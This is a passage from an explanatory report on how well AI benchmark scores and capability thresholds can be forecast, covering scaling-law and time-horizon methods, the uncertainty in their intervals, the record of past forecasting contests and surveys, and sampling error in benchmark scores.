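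The forecast is very sensitive to early scores. Suppose the best model scored 5% on a 100-question test last year and 10% this year. The curve through those two points reaches 51% three years from now. One fewer correct answer last year would raise that forecast to 68%, and one more would lower it to 37%.

More data helps with this problem only if the scores follow the assumed curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews existing data on predicting task scores from pretraining loss. The scores should fall on a straight line after the usual mathematical transformation, but they did so closely in 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

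The average error can still be small when conditions are good. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic curves missed by 3.56% on average across 66 tasks, and a neural network trained on other models' training histories missed by 1.99%. But the network also had earlier scores from the model it was predicting, which someone predicting another company's model a year ahead would not have.

### Going through a general ability score

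Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a forecaster can predict general ability first and then convert it into a benchmark score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared this two-step method with direct prediction. The paper fitted a straight line of general ability against release date or compute, using only models that were the best when released. It then fitted a logistic curve from general ability to the benchmark score, using all the models.

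They tried two measures of general ability. One is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested each method by hiding the later data, making a forecast, and comparing the forecast with the hidden data. The data covered 38 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard (IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro), which test skills such as following instructions, mathematics and graduate-level science. They sorted the models by date into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted each method on the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it on the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on, counting only errors on frontier models.

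| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from release date | Error starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

These are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1, an average that gives large misses more weight. The best route had an error of about 8 percentage points. If such errors were normally distributed and unbiased, a 95% prediction interval would extend about 16 points either way, so the interval for a forecast of 60% would run from 44% to 76%. The extra step doesn't always help, since going from compute through Elo gave the largest error.

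The backtest provides limited evidence, even with 38 models and six benchmarks. Few models are ever at the frontier, and Pimpale and colleagues had to skip any test group without one. Some test windows lasted only two months. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance, and a regulator can't learn much from either number about forecasts a year ahead.

They then used the Elo method to forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. Elo ratings were available for nearly all the frontier models, unlike the scores needed for the principal component. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would reach 87% and agents with a simple setup would reach 54%. On Cybench, a test of hacking, they predicted 66% and 55%, respectively.

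Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, about six points below the forecast for the best agents a month earlier. The forecast for when agents would reach 90% was even more accurate, with a central date of March 2026. Claude Mythos scored 93.9% in April. This is a good result for such a simple method, though the 95% interval for that date ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

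The third forecast, for the machine-learning research benchmark RE-Bench, had an even wider interval. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any plausible outcome would fall inside that interval, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong and nearly useless for deciding when to have safeguards ready.

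### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models reach the top, which leaves too short a history for long forecasts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many short histories into a long one. It works a bit like comparing two students who never took the same exam, by way of other students who took both. The formula is:

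score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but that is enough to connect the models and benchmarks to one another.

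The units are arbitrary. On the paper's scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and an α of 2, GPT-5 would score 33%. After another year of progress at the central rate, the forecast score would be 60%, with a range of 55% to 65% across the interval.

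That range covers only uncertainty about the average trend, not the scatter of individual scores around what a general index predicts. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a similar one-number model to AI benchmarks and finds a typical scatter of 0.449 units on the scale of z in the logistic formula. If the same scatter applied here, an AI model with a predicted score of 60% would have a 95% range of about 38% to 78%, even if the forecaster knew its general capability exactly.

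Some of this scatter reflects real differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They also found that Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model that is unusually good at biology for its general level could therefore exceed a biology capability threshold even though the index places it below.

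### Tracking the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures capability by how long a task takes a human professional. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while it times them. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a logistic curve:

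chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values that roughly fit Claude Opus 4.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, a length METR calls the 80% time horizon.

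METR then plots the horizons against release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives a doubling time that can be used to forecast future horizons. For example, a five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months will be ten hours in seven months and twenty in fourteen.

The difficulty in extrapolating benchmark scores is choosing which past models to include. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, gives different doubling times for different starting years.

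| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Implied growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | Not given for the revised trend | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold (4.8 to 10.6) |
| From 2024 | 89 days | Not given | 17-fold |

Fitting the trend to data from 2023 onward gives a 95% interval of about 5-fold to 11-fold growth in horizons over a year. Starting in 2019 or 2024 instead gives a result outside that range. There is a reasonable case for each start year, since an earlier start provides more data but recent years are more likely to resemble the next one.

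*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new figures put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year.

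The horizons have wide intervals, mostly because there are few long tasks. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. The January revision raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, and the estimate became 5.3 hours, with a narrower interval from 2.8 to 12. By October, after METR also corrected a modeling mistake, its data file gave 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

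Much of that improvement disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could do most of the long tasks too. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of about thirteen months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

Forecasters also combine the two approaches by converting a general capability score into a time horizon. Donahue (2026) did this for Mythos in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, before METR had tested the model. The conversion fitted 14 earlier models almost perfectly and gave Mythos a horizon of 16 hours. This estimate can't be checked well, because when METR added an early version of Mythos in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

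Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Uncertainty about the slope is enough to produce a spread that wide. After three years, slopes of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year give index values 0.66 units apart, which under their conversion is a factor of about eleven in the horizon.

Converted horizons also reflect the peculiarities of METR's tasks, which are cleaner than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from the Epoch index with figures for research tasks inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A regulator who cares about real research therefore shouldn't treat a converted horizon as a forecast of how AI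 will perform on it. The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' tasks are of a different kind.

### What the published intervals leave out

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a random sample of its task groups, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again to each sample. It then reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Other forecasters use a bootstrap or a formula with a similar purpose.

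This captures much of the noise in the scores, the effect of having few tasks or models, and the resulting uncertainty about the slope. But every new fit uses the same type of curve and the same past data, so the results don't account for the possibility that the curve type is wrong or that the trend will change.

| Source of error | An example of its size | Do published intervals usually include it? |
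|---|---|---|
| Noise in scores | 95% range of 38% to 78% around a predicted 60% | Mostly, though often not for a single new score |
| Few tasks or models | Often a factor of two either way in a time horizon | Yes |
| Uncertain slope | Doubling time of 107 to 161 days | Yes |
| Wrong type of curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to twice as long | No |
| Change in the trend | Progress almost twice as fast after April 2024 | No |

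Even for noise, METR's bootstrap is incomplete, because it treats the human time for each task as exact. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had measured human times, and the rest were estimates. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty and found that the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would matter much more, shifting the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

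Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. Such an error does affect when models appear to reach a fixed threshold. If the threshold is a horizon of 40 hours and the measured horizons are all 2.3 times too long, models will appear to reach it about four months early at the current pace.

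METR (2026) tested how much its results depended on the logistic curve by refitting the data with about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%.

With a logistic fit, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so removing them made the curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

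METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7, almost entirely because of a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well. Most of the alternative curves gave horizons inside the published intervals, though METR notes that those intervals are very wide. More tasks will narrow the intervals but won't make the curve more correct, so the choice of curve will matter more as the data improve.

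Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, and dropping the assumption moved some horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

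They also warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the pattern of shorter ones. Horizons could rise quickly with little real progress if difficulty again increases only slightly with task length, or barely move for months despite real progress if difficulty increases steeply.

The type of curve may not matter much for ranking models, but it could affect whether a model crosses a threshold. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with exponential decay on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. However, horizons of 20 and 60 hours are of the same order of magnitude, and a threshold at 40 hours would separate them.

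Ho and colleagues tested their method by extrapolating the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived and the trend changed. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose that date because it was the hardest one for their method, so the small miss is somewhat encouraging.

However, the best fit with one bend in the trend puts that bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterward. The 95% interval around the single trend was 0.45 to 0.67, which contains neither rate. That interval may be valid for the average rate over the whole period, but a forecaster needs the rate that will apply next year.

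One response is to watch for changes and update quickly. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none. A regulator that tightened its rules at every alarm would often be reacting to noise.

The trend may have changed again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anyone who extended the old trend from October 2025 would have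 expected progress that took about six months to take twelve.

The size of the change also depends on which curve is fitted. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment, refits METR's data with a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This curve also fits quite well, and it implies slower future growth than a simple doubling of the rate. Outsiders can do little to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

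Few forecasters have published enough intervals for anyone to check how often those intervals contain the true value. METR's January revision allows a small test because it lists old and new horizons for seven models. Six of the new values fall inside the old 95% intervals. The exception is a version of GPT-4 whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0.

Six out of seven is about what one would expect from 95% intervals if the two measurements were independent. They weren't, because METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks and modified only some of them. The old and new values should therefore have agreed more often than the intervals imply.

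The doubling-time estimates did worse. Using the original tasks, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with a 95% interval of 129 to 211. The January revision lowered the estimate to 131 days, barely inside that interval. By November it was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, outside the original interval and only just inside the revised one of 107 to 161. The November estimate used a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the shift. Both revisions implied faster progress than the original trend.

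## How wrong have forecasts of benchmark scores been?

People forecasting by judgment have mostly underestimated progress, as METR's original trend did. Since 2021, contest and survey participants have predicted the benchmark scores AI would reach by fixed dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with the results.

### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

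Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts from a forecasting contest with the results. The best model had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, an error of 38 points. They hadn't expected scores above 50% until 2025, about three years later. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell outside their intervals.

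The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. Models scored somewhat higher than the forecast of 73.0% on recognizing what happens in videos, and somewhat lower than the forecast of 70.4% on recognizing images altered to fool them.

Two circumstances partly excuse the miss on MATH. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, and the error would have been much smaller if it had come out slightly later. Hypermind's software also limited how wide an interval forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented that even without this limit the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without the limit, and it gave roughly a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would exceed 50% in 2026, four years after they did.

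Most forecasters did better once they had seen how fast scores could rise. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives the best MATH score in June 2023 as 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast from a year earlier, so this time the forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The crowd at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Over the two years, Steinhardt checked six results against their forecast intervals, and three were above the interval.

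The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

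| Result | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four results that a forecaster thought were each 10% likely are harder to attribute to bad luck than one would be, though the four aren't independent, because the same general improvement in models drove them all.

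The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even worse. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, which models had passed by June 2023. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to foresee Minerva, which raised the record score from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022. They increased their forecasts in the tournament's second stage.

### One year ahead

The AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of the year. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they weren't typical experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded the forecasts on all five benchmark questions.

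| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error of the median | Individual 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | 86% |
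| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low | 77% |

This record is much better than the one from 2021. Overall, about 19% of the 80% intervals missed the result, close to the expected 20%. But this is limited evidence, because the 684 intervals cover only five results and most participants didn't give a valid interval. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, and the share in the table may be based on the older figure.

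Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, has the largest error. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations participants gave. Some had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. These participants were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, which a regulator relying on published scores would also have to do.

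On SWE-bench the forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted scores that were too high. They knew that companies worked hard on this benchmark and that scores often climb quickly toward the maximum, but progress slowed at around 80%.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the eventual result, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% above it, so the two errors largely cancelled out in the overall median.

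Other forecasts overshot by much more. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution between 52% and 78.5%. The actual score was 25 points below the median. Epoch AI's writer had also expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought in hindsight that they had given too much weight to the jump from o3.

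The survey also covered capability thresholds directly, by asking whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and 65% for the model's ability to act autonomously. Both ratings rose. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. That rating rose as well. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion.

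Specialists seem to have made the same mistake about biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would match virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Epoch AI, summarizing that year's research, wrote that superforecasters and biology experts "drastically" underestimated how much models would help.

### The experts whom legislators would ask

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is closer to the kind of group a legislature might turn to, because its organizers chose people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists.

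In 2025, the panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest problems, by the end of 2030. The best score was then 19%. The median expert expected 75%, a quarter of experts expected 60% or less, and 23% expected at least 90%. Members of the public expected 50%.

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models scored 94% by September 2026. The median expert's forecast was therefore more than four years too late. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but the score reached 40% a year before then.

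Todd gives two reasons for missing by so much. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated how S-shaped growth works at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was proved wrong even sooner. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, with a median forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, five years ahead of the median forecast. According to a note below the article, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2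 solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven points. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

By the spring of 2026 the panelists expected faster AI progress than before, but they still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, collected from April 20 to May 11. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Todd had forecast about six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October considered that forecast on track.

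AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the AI 2026 survey, which will test more fully whether forecasters have adjusted. The survey can't be scored yet because its questions concern the end of December.

### Two steep rises

When FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

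The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two models from around September. About half of the thirteen-month rise therefore came in roughly the last two months.

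The surveys above give no direct check on either rise, because AI 2025 opened before either benchmark existed and the expert panel's FrontierMath question left out Tier 4. A simple forecast made in July 2025 might have assumed that Tier 4 scores would climb the S-curve as fast as the easier tiers did during 2025. That forecast would have put the September 2026 score between 12% and 16%, depending on whether the starting score for the easier tiers came from OpenAI or Epoch AI. The actual score was six to eight times as high.

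### Errors in time

Legislators often care more about when a score will be reached than about its value on a particular day. Some forecasts have been too early, and the clearest example is the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best actual score was 74.5%. They estimated that progress across all their numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and later raised this estimate to 75%.

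| Forecast | Expected by | Reached | Models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (2021): MATH above 50% | June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years early |
| *AI 2027* (2025): SWE-bench Verified at 85% | Mid-2025 | By April 2026 | Up to 10 months late |
| AI 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified at 88% | December 2025 | By April 2026 | Up to 4 months late |
| Metaculus: FrontierMath at 65.7% | December 2025 | By September 2026 | Up to 9 months late |
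| LEAP experts (2025): FrontierMath at 75% | December 2030 | By September 2026 | More than 4 years early |
| LEAP experts (2025): LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) at 33% | December 2030 | About December 2025 | 5 years early |
| LEAP public (2026): 80% time horizon of 3 hours | December 2026 | May 2026 | 7 months early |

Where forecasters expected too much, models were late by months. Where they expected too little, models were often early by years.

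*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), from the *AI 2027* team, revises the team's view of that scenario's pace. It argues from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is now speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. This measure differs from benchmark scores, which rose more slowly than the scenario predicted.

Some forecasts of dates were about right. In July 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave 2026 a 41% chance, the highest of any year, in the question *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also credits an older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with correctly predicting that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

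An accurate final forecast can be misleading, however. The Metaculus community's final forecast for *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until the day it resolved, so the final forecast is little evidence of what anyone foresaw in 2021.

### Do people just remember the bad misses?

People write more about forecasts that failed badly than about ones that were roughly right, so the famous cases could exaggerate both the size of the errors and the tendency to underestimate progress.

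Before 2030, a forecast for that year can only be proved too low, which happens if a model passes it early. All the LEAP forecasts for 2030 that have failed so far were therefore too low, and this would be true even if the panel's errors were balanced. So the multi-year rows in the table above are weak evidence that the panel tends to forecast too low.

The fairest evidence comes from forecasts whose authors or organizers scored every question that had come due, so the results weren't picked for being badly wrong. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmark results in its first year, the 2022 tournament had four AI results, and AI 2025 had five. Models did better than the central forecast on 11 of these 13, although two of those 11 forecasts were nearly exact, and MATH and MMLU each appear twice.

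Prieto (2023) ran a larger test in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scoring all 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto checked where the result fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, results should be spread evenly across it, with about as many in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth.

Over all 69 questions, they were. The objection would have looked right if Prieto had stopped there. But the questions covered several subjects, and the errors differed between them. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The differences were too large to put down to chance. (Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work, so they may say less about AI than about supercomputers.)

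Prieto also found that when a result fell short of the forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. So the tendency of benchmark results to exceed forecasts doesn't make it safe to ignore the lower end of an interval.

On questions other than benchmark scores, forecasters have overestimated some quantities and underestimated others. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected machines to be capturing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, depending on the group, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Those in the AI 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also expected leading AI companies to have annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

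The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, has graded all 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These are mostly general predictions about the AI industry, so they can't show whether benchmark forecasts tend to be too high or too low, but they suggest that wrong predictions are fairly common.

In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra chose ten specific tasks and predicted how likely AI was to manage each by the end of the year. Cotra gave five of them an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance, then scored all ten predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). With over four months to go, AI had managed or probably managed three of the easier tasks, and perhaps one of the harder ones. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

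But the pace varied by area. AI's progress in mathematics was far ahead of Cotra's predictions, while AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, which may explain much of the bias in benchmark forecasts. Benchmarks need clear tasks and automatic scoring, so they tend to cover the work on which AI improves fastest.

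### Looking two years ahead

At the end of 2024, before o3 arrived, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. Less than two years later it was 94%. The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 69.6% in June 2023. A very low score on a new benchmark was therefore no assurance that models would stay below a threshold for two years. Scores on other benchmarks rose more slowly, such as SWE-bench Verified, which gained nine points in 2025, but a legislator couldn't have known in advance whether scores on the benchmark used in the law would rise quickly or slowly.

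Expert forecasts would have helped if the legislator had asked for more than a median. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the actual results an average chance of about 25%. For those questions, the score that experts gave a 25% chance of being exceeded would have been about right on average. For superforecasters, the legislator would have needed the score they gave a 10% chance of being exceeded.

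The same correction would have made a more bullish crowd's forecasts less accurate. The median forecast in AI 2025 was already close on three of the five benchmarks, counting a seven-point error on SWE-bench as close, and the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was 25 points too high before any adjustment. The right correction depends on who is forecasting and how far ahead, and four or five past surveys are too few to estimate it precisely.

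For a single benchmark, a legislator should have regarded errors of 10 or 20 points after one year as ordinary, and errors of 40 or more after two years as quite possible. It would have been reasonable to allow for models reaching a given score a year earlier or later than forecast, with much larger errors more likely on the early side. If a law passed in December 2024 had required safeguards from January 2027 for any model scoring above 60% on FrontierMath, models would have passed that score months before the law took effect.

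## How do saturation, contamination and weak elicitation distort a score?

A model's published score depends on its ability, but also on which questions the test contains, whether the model has seen them before, and how much help it gets. Grading a forecast against that score assumes that the score is right. When regulators apply a capability threshold, an inflated score can cause a false positive and a depressed score can cause a false negative.

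### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. The same model would do a little better on one sample than on another, and luck matters more when the sample is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score when every answer is simply right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 50% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 43% to 57%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,500 questions.

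The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled.

Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several runs helps only up to a point, because the questions stay the same. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, repeats can cut the standard error by at most 42%.

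Published rankings mostly ignore sampling error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for estimating it, reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models weren't statistically significant. Sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so near a threshold it produces both false positives and false negatives.

### Saturation

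As a benchmark approaches saturation, each further point represents a larger improvement in ability. Forecasters can calculate how much larger by inverting the logistic curve they fit to scores. This converts a score p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise linearly with ability if the curve is right.

Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.19, and going from 95% to 96% adds 0.23. One point therefore represents about five times as much change in ability at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as much at 99%.

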